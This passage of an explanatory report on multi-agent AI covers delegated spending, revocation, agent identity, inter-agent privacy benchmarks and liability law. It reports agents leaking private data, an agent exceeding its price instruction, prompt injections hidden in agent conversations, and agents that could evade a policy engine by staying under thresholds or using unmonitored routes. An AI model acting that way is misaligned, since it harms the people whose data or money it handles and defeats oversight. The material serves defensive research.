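If the glassware supplier doesn't reply, the order may still have gone through. Suppose the laboratory releases the $200 after an hour and the chemicals helper spends it. If the glassware charge then arrives, the total is $680. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is proof that the supplier did or did not charge it. If the laboratory never finds out, it has to write the money off. The helper that ordered the glassware can safely repeat the order under the same number if the supplier recognises the number and charges only once.

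If the helpers lose contact with the ledger, they must stop buying or risk overspending. Zhu and Wang prove that no design avoids this choice when both helpers can draw on the same money. The laboratory could give each helper $100 in advance for such periods and keep the other $300 in the ledger. Zhu and Wang support their design with proofs, automated checks of small models and crash tests on a local database, but have not tried it with a real payment service.

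The ledger covers only the permission it was created for. In *FactGate* (2026), a prototype that limits how much data agents can extract, a permission and everything delegated from it share one account, but a second permission from the same person gets a separate one. If the researcher approves another $500 for the same project on Wednesday, someone has to decide whether the project's limit is now $1,000.

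### Withdrawing permission halfway

On Wednesday afternoon the project loses its funding. The laboratory has spent $280, and the glassware supplier has still not answered about the $200 order. The researcher withdraws permission.

Cancelling the laboratory agent's task may leave the helpers running, and an order may be waiting in a supplier's queue even after every agent has stopped. Revoking the laboratory agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens it gave the helpers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that all three measures can succeed and a purchase can still go through afterwards. A complete withdrawal takes four steps:

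1. The ledger refuses new reservations, and the agents lose the power to delegate under this permission.
2. Each supplier, or the payment service that handles its charges, blocks further charges that depend on the permission.
3. The laboratory traces every order already on its way. The $200 stays reserved until the supplier confirms what happened.
4. The laboratory checks whether anyone else has authorised the helpers. If a second researcher also uses them, their work for that researcher can continue under the second permission.

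The withdrawal makes the remaining $20 unavailable at once, but it does not recover the $280. The laboratory would have to return the chemicals to get that money back, if the supplier accepts returns.

In a small set of scripted tests by Zhu and Wang, the second step, a block at the receiving service, stopped an action scheduled before the withdrawal. The action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or withdrew the permission only at its source. If a supplier can neither block an order nor report on it, Zhu and Wang require the system to record the result as indeterminate, however long the laboratory waits.

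South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem, especially for tokens that agents create offline, because there is no immediate way to pass a revocation down the chain. The OpenID Foundation has a framework for sending revocation notices, but it works only between services that have adopted it. The researcher can limit the possible loss in advance by capping the number of times a token can be used. South recommends this because an expiry date helps little against an agent that can place hundreds of orders in a minute. A token for three orders of at most $100 each cannot cost the researcher more than $300, even if the revocation arrives late, as long as the suppliers share a count of the orders. Without a shared count, each supplier could accept three.

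If an attacker has taken over the laboratory agent, the university has to remove the agent's identity from every system that recognises it, not just withdraw one permission. This is much like closing the accounts of an employee who leaves.

### When should a person approve?

The researcher could approve every order, which would be manageable for three orders a week. South describes an advertising agent that is given one instruction, to move money to the most effective campaigns, and makes hundreds of changes in a few seconds. Nobody could review each change in that time, and South argues that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading. South and colleagues make the same argument and cite research on security staff who face too many alerts, but neither source measures the effect in users of agents.

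Approval is most useful for orders that are expensive, unusual or hard to reverse, especially when the person knows something the agent doesn't, for example that the laboratory's freezer is full. The researcher might allow orders below $100 from approved suppliers and review the rest. If one order in ten costs more than that, the researcher gets one request instead of ten. The threshold should apply to total spending with each supplier over a few days, because an agent could otherwise split a $180 order into two of $90.

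With a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the authorisation server sends the request to the researcher's phone, and the agent continues with other tasks while it waits. The request can include a description of the action. Mistakes are easier to spot if the message names the item, the supplier, the helper that asked and the remaining balance than if it only reads "Approve $180?"

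People can also approve rules in advance. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and check the result. One careful review can then replace many hurried ones, but an error they miss affects every later order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol combines the two approaches. The user signs a general instruction and then approves the specific purchase, but the agent can give that approval itself if the purchase exactly meets conditions the user set beforehand.

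In *FactGate*, a person approves every new delegation. An agent can keep making requests under the permissions it already has, but it cannot create more helpers with access to the data on its own. The laboratory agent would need two approvals, one for each helper, instead of one for every order. But it would have to wake the researcher to start a third helper overnight.

### Who vouches for an agent?

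A signature on a delegation token proves only that someone used a particular cryptographic key. The supplier still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the researcher.

A central identity provider or registry can check who the researcher is, register the agent and confirm both identities to suppliers. OpenID Connect works this way, and South and colleagues value its tested software for renewing and revoking tokens. If the agent misbehaves, the provider can end its access to every service that relies on that registration.

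The same power makes the provider a gatekeeper. It could charge high fees, reject a competitor's agents or remove an agent by mistake. A researcher whose agent was removed would have to persuade the provider to reinstate it before ordering from any of those suppliers again. The provider can also track which services each agent uses. If every large vendor runs its own scheme, agents may need many identities, and South warns that developers would have to build a separate connection for each.

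In a decentralised system, the agent's owner creates an identifier and a key without asking anyone. Organisations can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent. The university might certify that the agent belongs to the chemistry department. The agent can show this credential to a supplier without revealing the researcher's other details, and the university need not learn about each order. South and colleagues consider this better for privacy, but renewing and revoking credentials at scale would take further work.

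Anyone can create another key at almost no cost. If a supplier gives each new customer $50 of credit, someone with 100 keys can collect $5,000. A banned agent can also return with a new key. The supplier can use a key to confirm that an agent is the same one that ordered last month, but not to check whether a new agent has the same owner as an earlier one.

Central systems have this problem too if they let anyone register. MCP let any client obtain credentials automatically, which South criticises for creating large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person or company. One proposed improvement is for each client to publish its details at a web address, but web addresses are also cheap.

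The supplier could demand a deposit, as in the proposed research market, which would again favour wealthy customers, or it could require a credential from an organisation it trusts. Requiring a credential gives issuers back some power over who may buy, but no single university decides this if the supplier accepts credentials from many. A researcher without a university would still have to find an issuer. The supplier may not need any identification to share a public price list.

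Measures that protect privacy can make dishonest agents harder to exclude. An identity provider can give each supplier a different identifier for the same agent, so that suppliers can't combine their records to track the researcher's purchases. But they also can't warn one another about an agent that doesn't pay unless the provider agrees to match the identifiers.

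## What may one agent tell another?

Even when a supplier knows whose agent is placing an order and how much that agent may spend, the two agents still need rules about what they may tell each other. Suppose the laboratory's agent reads the researcher's home address to arrange a courier delivery there. If the agent later includes the address in a question to a manufacturer about a faulty pump, it reveals information the manufacturer doesn't need. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which examines what agents reveal when they call outside tools, uses a similar example to distinguish permission to read information from permission to pass it on.

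A login can't control what an agent passes on. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares access control to a gate because it only determines whether an agent may reach something. Once the agent has an address, for example, access control no longer affects where the agent sends it.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging privacy by whether information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from, which she called contextual integrity. Under this theory a patient can tell a doctor something very private without any loss of privacy, while an ordinary fact can do harm in the wrong hands. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five elements that describe a flow:

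- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality

A flow respects privacy only if all five fit the norms of the setting. Suppose Daniel, a technician, has a hospital appointment on Thursday from 10 to 11, and his agent can read it in his calendar. The personnel department's agent asks why he will be away, and so does the agent of his colleague Anna, who wants to arrange a meeting.

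| Element | Personnel department asks | Anna's agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel |
| Sender | Daniel's agent | Daniel's agent |
| Recipient | The personnel department | Anna |
| Type of information | Medical reason for an absence | Medical reason for an absence |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to record medical leave | None, so Anna may tell anyone |
| Does the flow fit the norms? | Usually | No, unless Daniel has agreed |

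Daniel's agent needs to tell Anna's only that he is busy from 10 to 11. It can leave out the reason, but it has to do so consistently. If it normally explains his absences and declines only when the reason is medical, Anna can guess from the refusal that the reason is medical.

The norms themselves are harder to write down. Daniel may be happy for Anna to know if they are close friends, and *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what counts as a breach. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) gives the example of a roommate's agent asking his agent whether he has bought dish soap recently. He would welcome this question, but not one about the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought, although his agent needs the same order history to answer both.

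Hylak concludes that agents will need something like social skills, because software that only controls access to the order history can't distinguish the two questions. He also quotes users of the personal assistant Instinct, whose agents already contact one another. One user wrote in September 2026 that his agent had asked his sister's for her Netflix code. Others don't want the model to decide what to share, at least when an organisation can classify the information in advance.

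### Rules for a sequence of actions

Suppose a university's agent helps to prepare patents and arranges meetings with an industrial partner, so it is allowed to read a confidential patent file and to email the partner. The university wants to prevent the agent from emailing the partner after reading the file. Software that checks each action separately will miss this breach, because both actions are allowed.

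Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a formal model for rules of this kind. Before each action, a program called a policy engine calculates a score for every rule:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The score depends on four inputs:

- *A* is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- *P* is the path so far, which lists the steps the agent has completed with their inputs and outputs.
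- *s* is the proposed next action, including its content but not its result, which doesn't exist yet.
- Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data.

The output is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always produce the same output, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action and returns 0 or 1. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't count as a rule in this model, because it makes a breach less likely without blocking it.

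One of the example rules covers messages to outsiders. It divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has read so far by the highest level on the scale. If the university rates its documents from 0 to 4, the rule produces these scores:

| Proposed action | Highest level read before it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public brochure (level 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Email the partner | 0 | 0 |
| Read the patent file (level 3) | 0 | 0 |
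| Email the partner again | 3 | 0.75 |

The engine can store the highest level and update it after each step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path. It then combines the scores of all the rules into the probability that the action breaks at least one, which is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. If a second rule gives the email a score of 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The engine then allows the email, pauses the agent to ask a person, or blocks the email and ends the task, depending on thresholds the university sets.

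Some breaches involve two agents. In a bank, an advisory agent might read about a confidential deal and then delegate a task to an agent on the trading side. Enforcing the rule that keeps the two sides apart requires the shared record, because the trading agent's own path doesn't show what the advisory agent has read.

The rule for outside messages is crude because it scores an email by what the agent has read, not by what the email contains. Once the agent has opened the patent file, even an email that only confirms a meeting room scores 0.75. Many rules together can also block harmless actions. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 combine to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, although none would be concerning alone. The formula also assumes the rules are independent, so it counts a fact twice if two rules respond to it.

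Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave several problems open:

- Nobody has collected enough records of real breaches to show that a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of one. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a policy engine that treats the scores as measures of severity instead.
- An agent that can write and run code may send data by a route the engine doesn't monitor. One with a long memory might learn to keep each step below the threshold.
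- If the agent asks a helper to read the patent file, the engine has to add some of the helper's history to the agent's own. Kaptein and colleagues would pass on at least the highest sensitivity level, but have not settled what else to include.
- The engine's log holds copies of the confidential data it is supposed to protect.
- The model covers one organisation. The university's engine can stop an email to the partner, but it has no view of what the partner's agents do with one that got through.

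### How often do agents reveal too much?

Early privacy tests examined only an agent's final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a leak these tests would have missed. In a healthcare system, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent before returning a harmless appointment confirmation.

Researchers ran 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each, a coordinator and a worker shared a task, and the researchers counted a leak if a message contained private data that the task didn't require. Messages between the agents leaked private data in 68.8% of runs, and final answers did in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, the agents leaked data internally but the final answer didn't. Agents leaked about as often in the half of the runs that involved no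 attack as in the half that did. The models are now old, and both agents belonged to one system, so a leak in this test doesn't mean that an outsider saw the data.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each of its 265 scenarios describes a team making a decision, such as whether a hospital can discharge a patient. Rules determine the correct decision and which facts it requires, and the team can always reach that decision without anyone's private information. All the agents had strict instructions to protect privacy. The table shows averages over eight models. A private or irrelevant fact counts as passed on if it appeared in any of three runs.

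| Arrangement | Unsuitable facts passed on | Necessary facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that can read everything | 36.8% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| One agent per person, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| One agent per person, without a coordinator | 19.0% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Separate agents passed on fewer facts they should have withheld, but largely because they shared less overall. Even the best combination of model and arrangement leaked something or missed a necessary fact in 79.6% of runs. Separate agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol gathered more of the facts they needed when the researchers gave them a partly shared memory. But more information also reached people who should not have had it, because it stayed in a store that every agent could read.

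Leak rates depended heavily on the kind of fact. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, leaked personal details that had nothing to do with the task only 0.2% of the time. It leaked private details attached to a necessary fact 35.7% of the time, and facts that only looked relevant 42.9% of the time. Daniel's hospital visit is one of the riskier details, because it is the reason for the absence that Anna's agent needs to know about.

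In *AgentSocialBench*, Wang and Jiang (2026) measured how much private information agents reveal to each other. Without privacy instructions, eight models stated or hinted at 14% to 29% of the private items when they dealt with another person's agent, for example when two people's fitness agents arranged a joint workout and one had to keep its user's heart condition private. The range was 40% to 67% when one person's own agents worked together, for example when a health agent briefed the agent that plans social events.

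Privacy instructions made agents less likely to state a private fact outright, but they increased overall leakage between different people's agents. The instructions suggested phrases such as "has some health considerations", and agents began to use them where they would otherwise have said nothing. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox. The increase depends on counting such hints as leaks, although the benchmark treats a very similar phrase as a safe substitute for a cancer diagnosis. In Daniel's case the hint would do harm, since "busy from 10 to 11" answers Anna's question without it.

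Longer conversations also increase the risk. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of small open models hold 4,410 different conversations, and found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one. Llama 3.1 8B revealed only 0.8% of the facts it should have withheld, but also shared only 24.5% of those the task required. The model that shared the largest proportion of the required facts, 45.6%, revealed 4.7% of the private ones. The invented users had an average of 147 personal facts each. If 100 of these were private in a given conversation, that model would reveal about five of them.

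Passing a single test is weak evidence that an agent will not leak information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents that worked alone with email, documents and other applications. Leakage in one run ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%, and repeating each task five times added 4 to 19 percentage points. *ConVerse* (2025) tested deliberate attacks, hiding more than 800 of them in plausible conversations between agents. Privacy violations occurred in up to 88% of cases, according to *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), which cites the *ConVerse* results.

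The percentages from these experiments aren't comparable, because some experiments count runs with at least one leak and others count individual facts. The experiments also used invented people and documents, and language models did most of the scoring. The results are good evidence that current models make many mistakes about what to share, but they don't measure how often agents in use today reveal secrets to other companies.

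### Sending less

The simplest protection is to leave out whatever the recipient doesn't need. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) cites a study in which agents, when asked directly, usually judged correctly whether a disclosure was appropriate, but often leaked the same kind of information while carrying out a task. This suggests using a separate check, with no task to finish, to judge disclosures.

Gupta and colleagues tested such checks on a single agent. PrivacyChecker, the least costly, reduced the share of unsuitable facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%. El Yagoubi and colleagues filtered the messages and memory that agents shared in 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of completed tasks from 78.6% to 73.9%. Filtering only the final answers had no effect on internal leaks.

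The researchers had listed in advance which fields each task required, and the message filter relied on that list. A hospital could write such a list for appointments, but could hardly write one for every question that one colleague's agent might ask another's. Leaving out too much also has drawbacks in business, since disclosure helped simulated companies reach deals.

An owner can also divide the information among several agents. Hylak suggests that a therapy agent should have plenty of personal context but no way to contact a co-worker. Daniel's therapy agent then couldn't reveal his diagnosis to Anna directly, whatever her agent asks, but it could still pass it on through another of his agents.

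### Fixed message formats

Daniel's agent could answer every question about his calendar with a form that has three fields: start time, end time, and "free" or "busy". The form has no field for a reason, so the agent can't give one even if its model misjudges the situation. The form also limits what Anna's agent can ask, which makes persuasion harder.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes two firewalls for an agent's messages. One replaces private details in outgoing information with more general ones, for instance by removing the identifying parts of a home address. The other converts incoming messages from ordinary language into a closed format, which removes text that might manipulate the agent.

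A form works well for repeated, predictable exchanges such as appointments and orders. It is less useful when the agents have to solve an unexpected problem, and adding a "comments" field brings back the original risk. Even a strict form can reveal a pattern. If it shows that Daniel is busy every Thursday from 10 to 11 for six months, a colleague may guess that he is having medical treatment.

### Labels that travel with the data

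Data can be labelled with whom it concerns and who may receive it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, all their restrictions apply to the result. For example, if the university and its lawyers may see the patent file, and the university and the partner may see the research contract, only the university may see a summary that draws on both.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the owner registers sensitive records with such labels before the work begins. Software outside the agent tracks which records the agent has encountered. Before the agent sends a message, a separate language model compares it with those records, so it can detect a paraphrase as well as an exact copy. This comparison addresses the weakness of the rule for outside messages, which would also hold up an email about a meeting room. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels from one agent's messages to the next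 and blocks a forbidden transfer unless the task requires it and the recipient is authorised.

Labels tend to accumulate because an agent that reads many files collects the restrictions of all of them, until it is not allowed to send anything to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. It happens because a language model mixes everything it reads, and software can't easily tell which source influenced which sentence. One remedy, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is to hide the contents of files from the model that plans the work and have a second, isolated model process them.

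Software can also lose track of data as it moves between agents. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tracker called NeuroTaint and compares it with an earlier one, FIDES, in tests run by NeuroTaint's developers. Of 30 flows that crossed from one session or agent to another, FIDES detected 5 and NeuroTaint 28. In 140 control cases where no data had passed, FIDES raised false alarms in 94 and NeuroTaint in one.

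### Proofs that reveal only yes or no

Sometimes the recipient needs a trustworthy answer but not the data behind it. Suppose the coffee supplier wants to know whether the shop can pay $400. The shop's agent could send a bank statement, but that would also show the owner's salary and other suppliers' prices. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can instead show that a balance signed by the bank is at least $400 and reveal nothing else about the account.

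A related technique, selective disclosure, lets the holder of a signed credential show only some of its statements. The recipient can check these without seeing the rest, as *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) explains. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) gives the example of proving that someone is at least 18 without disclosing other personal details. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), one such proof took about 14.7 milliseconds to create and 13.8 to check. That is roughly 140 times as long as checking an ordinary signature, but far less time than a language model needs to write a reply.

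Several yes-or-no answers can together reveal the secret. If the balance is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, the supplier can find it with ten questions by halving the range each time, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The shop's agent therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the content of each answer.

A proof is also only as reliable as the statement it is based on. If the bank signed last month's balance, the proof may be valid even though the money is gone. *AI Identity* also points out that cryptographic proofs can't show whether someone has manipulated the agent's reasoning. Such proofs suit facts that a trusted body has already certified, but they would do little to help decide what to tell Anna.

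### After the data has left

Suppose the university's agent sends information to the industrial partner, and the partner's agents then share it with their own suppliers. The university's permission checks and policy engine have no effect there, so any remaining protection depends on how the university limited the original message.

| Limit | What the partner holds | Does it still protect the data? |
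|---|---|---|
| Sending less | The facts the university chose to send | Yes for facts left out, no for facts sent |
| Fixed format | The contents of the fields | Yes for anything without a field, no for the rest |
| Labels | The data and its restrictions | Only if the partner's software keeps and enforces the labels |
| Yes-or-no proof | The answer | Yes for the underlying data, no for the answer |

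Of these limits, only labels can restrict what the partner does with information it has received, and they depend on the partner's cooperation. The two organisations could agree to use the same labels and let each other inspect the logs, but a member of the partner's staff could still copy the text into an unlabelled document.

If the university finds that it sent the patent file by mistake, it can ask the partner to delete it. Labels would help the partner find copies and summaries, provided the labels stayed attached at each step. Without labels, the partner could delete the original email but still have a description of the invention in an agent's memory, in words that a search for the file would not match.

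## Who answers for the outcome, and what do laws and standards require?

Information that one company passes to another can also do harm if it is wrong. Suppose the shop's ordering agent is negotiating a fixed price for coffee with the supplier's sales agent. To find the current market price, it asks a market-data company's agent, which replies "14". The ordering agent takes this to mean US$14 a bag and agrees to buy 400 bags at US$13 each. But the data company quotes in Canadian dollars, so the market price is only about US$10. The shop has committed to paying about US$1,200 too much.

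Every login was valid, and every agent stayed within its permissions. To get its money back, the shop has to find out what went wrong, obtain the records that prove it, and show that another company has a legal duty to pay.

### Which records would show the cause?

Attribution means establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome. Reid and colleagues note that with a single agent, this mostly requires keeping records. With several agents, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and in this case three companies hold the evidence.

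| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The ordering agent's log | The shop | The question, the reply "14" and the agent's price limit |
| The data agent's log | The data company | The source of the figure and its currency |
| The sales agent's log | The supplier | Whether $13 was an unusual price for such an order |
| The contract | The shop and the supplier | The agreed terms and any rule about mistakes |

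The shop can read only its own log and the contract. From these it can tell that the data agent replied "14", but not whether the source had named a currency that the agent left out. The shop's agreement with the data company might give it a right to see more, but otherwise it may have to go to court. The supplier probably has no agreement with the data company.

Even complete logs might not show that one party was solely at fault. The data agent left out the currency, the ordering agent assumed one, and either could have prevented the mistake. Reid and colleagues point out that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

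The companies could prepare for a dispute by agreeing on how to keep records. All three would write the same transaction number in their logs and send one another a digital fingerprint of each entry, while keeping the contents private. If the data company later produced an altered entry reading "14 Canadian dollars", its fingerprint would not match the one the shop originally received. The fingerprints would reveal later changes to a log, but not entries that were false when first written.

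### Linking an agent to someone who can answer for it

A court can't order an agent to pay damages, because an agent is not a legal entity. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared technical systems that would connect agents to people or companies that can answer for them. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer alongside the training of individual drivers. Their proposals for attribution have three parts:

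- Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver.
- Certification attaches statements to an agent, for example about which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data.
- An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, like the tail number on an aircraft, and can carry its certificates and a link to its owner.

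An ID would help most when a task passes through several agents. Suppose the data agent had started a helper, and the helper left out the currency. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token works only for a particular service, so it can't trace the helper to the agent that created it, or link one agent's dealings with several companies. An ID that every company recognised could do both.

A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it in a dispute, as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask for the name and on what grounds. Less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and leaked records of an agent's activity would help attackers choose their targets.

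A certificate's reliability depends on the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because dishonest websites had more to gain from it. A certificate describing the data agent as "accurate" could mislead the shop in the same way. A claim that the agent always states the currency would be much easier to check.

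Some of the proposals need wide adoption, but the shop could use others alone. It could require the manager's approval for any contract above $1,000 and keep a record of each approval. The manager might have noticed the price, and if not, the record would show who accepted it. Chan and colleagues also propose mechanisms for undoing an agent's actions, but the shop could not undo a contract without the supplier's consent.

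Registration doesn't help when a harmful agent was never registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such an agent to its owner through the vendor that runs it. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost every time when nobody tried to remove them. To trace owners who try to hide, the researchers designed canaries whose meaning survives paraphrasing, so that filtering them out also makes the agent worse at its task. The method requires the vendor's cooperation, and it would probably fail if the owner ran the agent on their own computers.

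### A contract that nobody read

In many American states, two programs can already bind their owners to a contract. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that becomes law in each state that adopts it. Section 14, which the Minnesota Legislature enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The shop therefore can't get out of its purchase merely by showing that nobody read the terms.

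The Act doesn't settle whether a mistake cancels the contract. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with another party's electronic agent if the agent gave no chance to correct it. This doesn't help the shop, because its own agent made the error. For such errors, the Act relies on any error-checking procedure the companies agreed to use, and otherwise on the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, a company that merely misjudged the market price usually has to keep its bargain.

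In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text that deals more directly with AI, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It covers systems whose output nobody can fully predict, but it binds no one until a country enacts it. The guide by UNCITRAL (2025) explains how the articles should work.

Under article 6, a contract is not invalid merely because it depends on changing information from an outside source, such as a market price. So the wrong figure alone would not invalidate the shop's purchase.

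Under Article 7, the two companies can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action the purchase was, perhaps by accepting a platform's rules. Without such an agreement, the purchase is attributed to the person who used the system to make it. A court would consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The purchase would very probably count as the shop's, even if a vendor ran the ordering agent.

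UNCITRAL also uses the word "attribution", but more narrowly, to mean identifying the person behind an agent's output. Other law determines what caused a mistake and who is liable for it. The data company contributed to the shop's loss but was not a party to the coffee contract. To recover the $1,200 from the company, the shop would probably have to rely on the terms of its data purchase, which may exclude liability for wrong figures.

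### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the manager had told the ordering agent to pay no more than $12, but it agreed to $13. The supplier could not see that instruction. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output, so the purchase would still count as the shop's even though the manager did not expect it.

Article 8 of the Model Law contains an optional exception. The supplier cannot rely on an agent's action if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. A price of $13 would probably stand, since customers often pay slightly more than they need to. The shop would have a better case if its agent had ordered 4,000 bags after years of ordering 40, because the supplier should have noticed the unusual quantity. Article 8 also covers interference by outsiders,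 which could include a prompt injection, but again only if the supplier had reason to notice that something was wrong.

This test is harder to apply when no person at the supplier saw the order. The supplier can't simply plead ignorance, because it is enough that a reasonable person in its position would have known. The drafters considered a rule for determining what a company knows or intends when it acts through software, but left this to judges. A court might look at how the supplier programmed its agent and the circumstances in which the supplier used it. Courts could reach different conclusions about an agent that handles thousands of orders a day and can't see customers' past purchases.

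An employee who exceeds instructions can also bind the employer if the other side had good reason to believe the employee had authority. UNCITRAL leaves that body of law in place but treats an automated system as a tool with no will or legal personality. The Ninth Circuit likewise classed Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool in the dispute over access to Amazon. This view prevents a business from escaping responsibility by blaming its software, but it makes the shop bear the risk of a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The Model Law preserves any claim the shop has against its vendor but does not create one.

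Companies can settle much of this in their contract. The shop and its supplier could agree that an order above $2,000 isn't binding until a person at the shop confirms it, and that each must produce its logs within a week of a dispute. Algorithmic trading platforms already have rules for reversing erroneous transactions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are working with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms for such contracts, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

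### Who has duties under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act regulates the safety and transparency of AI systems. Some of its duties concern records and warnings that could prevent or explain a bad coffee contract, but it does not set rules for who pays for one. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents.

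*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles: the model provider supplies the language model, the system provider builds it into an agent, and the deployer uses the agent. One company can have several of these roles. In the shop's case, they might belong to a large AI company, a small software firm and the shop itself.

The legal requirements for an agent depend more on what it does and whose rights it affects than on its design. The EU AI Act sets few requirements for an agent that orders coffee but classifies one that screens job applicants as high-risk. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, providers and deployers outside Europe may also have to comply if people use their system's output in the EU.

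The transparency rules and most of the rest of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists agents among the examples of such systems. A chatbot for the shop's customers would fall under this rule, but a sales agent that communicates only with other agents apparently would not, so the ordering agent could negotiate with it without either company receiving a notice. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could be part of the existing duty to inform people.

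EU lawmakers moved the deadline for complying with the rules on high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For high-risk AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, the deadline is 2 August 2028. Deployers will then have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, but this duty would not give them access to the logs of another company's agent.

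Official guidance on agents is still developing. Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. In July, the Commission approved the content of guidelines on the transparency rules, and these guidelines include wording on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). They were to apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission describes its broader thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

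### Systems assembled from several companies' agents

Suppose an employer's recruitment agent ranks applicants after asking one company's agent to verify their degrees and another company's agent to score a writing test. Each outside agent does a limited task, but both help decide who gets an interview.

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), several systems whose outputs influence a decision are classified as one system under these guidelines. The employer therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing recruitment into apparently harmless steps. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators.

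Classifying the agents as one system does not determine who its provider is. The company that verifies degrees may not know that its answers contribute to a ranking. Under the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it, or by changing an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that connects the agents might therefore take on a provider's duties, such as technical documentation and risk management, even though it cannot examine the outside agents' models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification.

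The combination may also change after the employer has assessed it. If the recruitment agent can search a registry, it might use one degree-checking agent on Monday and another on Tuesday. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also note that legal scholars see strain in the Act's assumptions that products are separate, risks are stable and roles are fixed.

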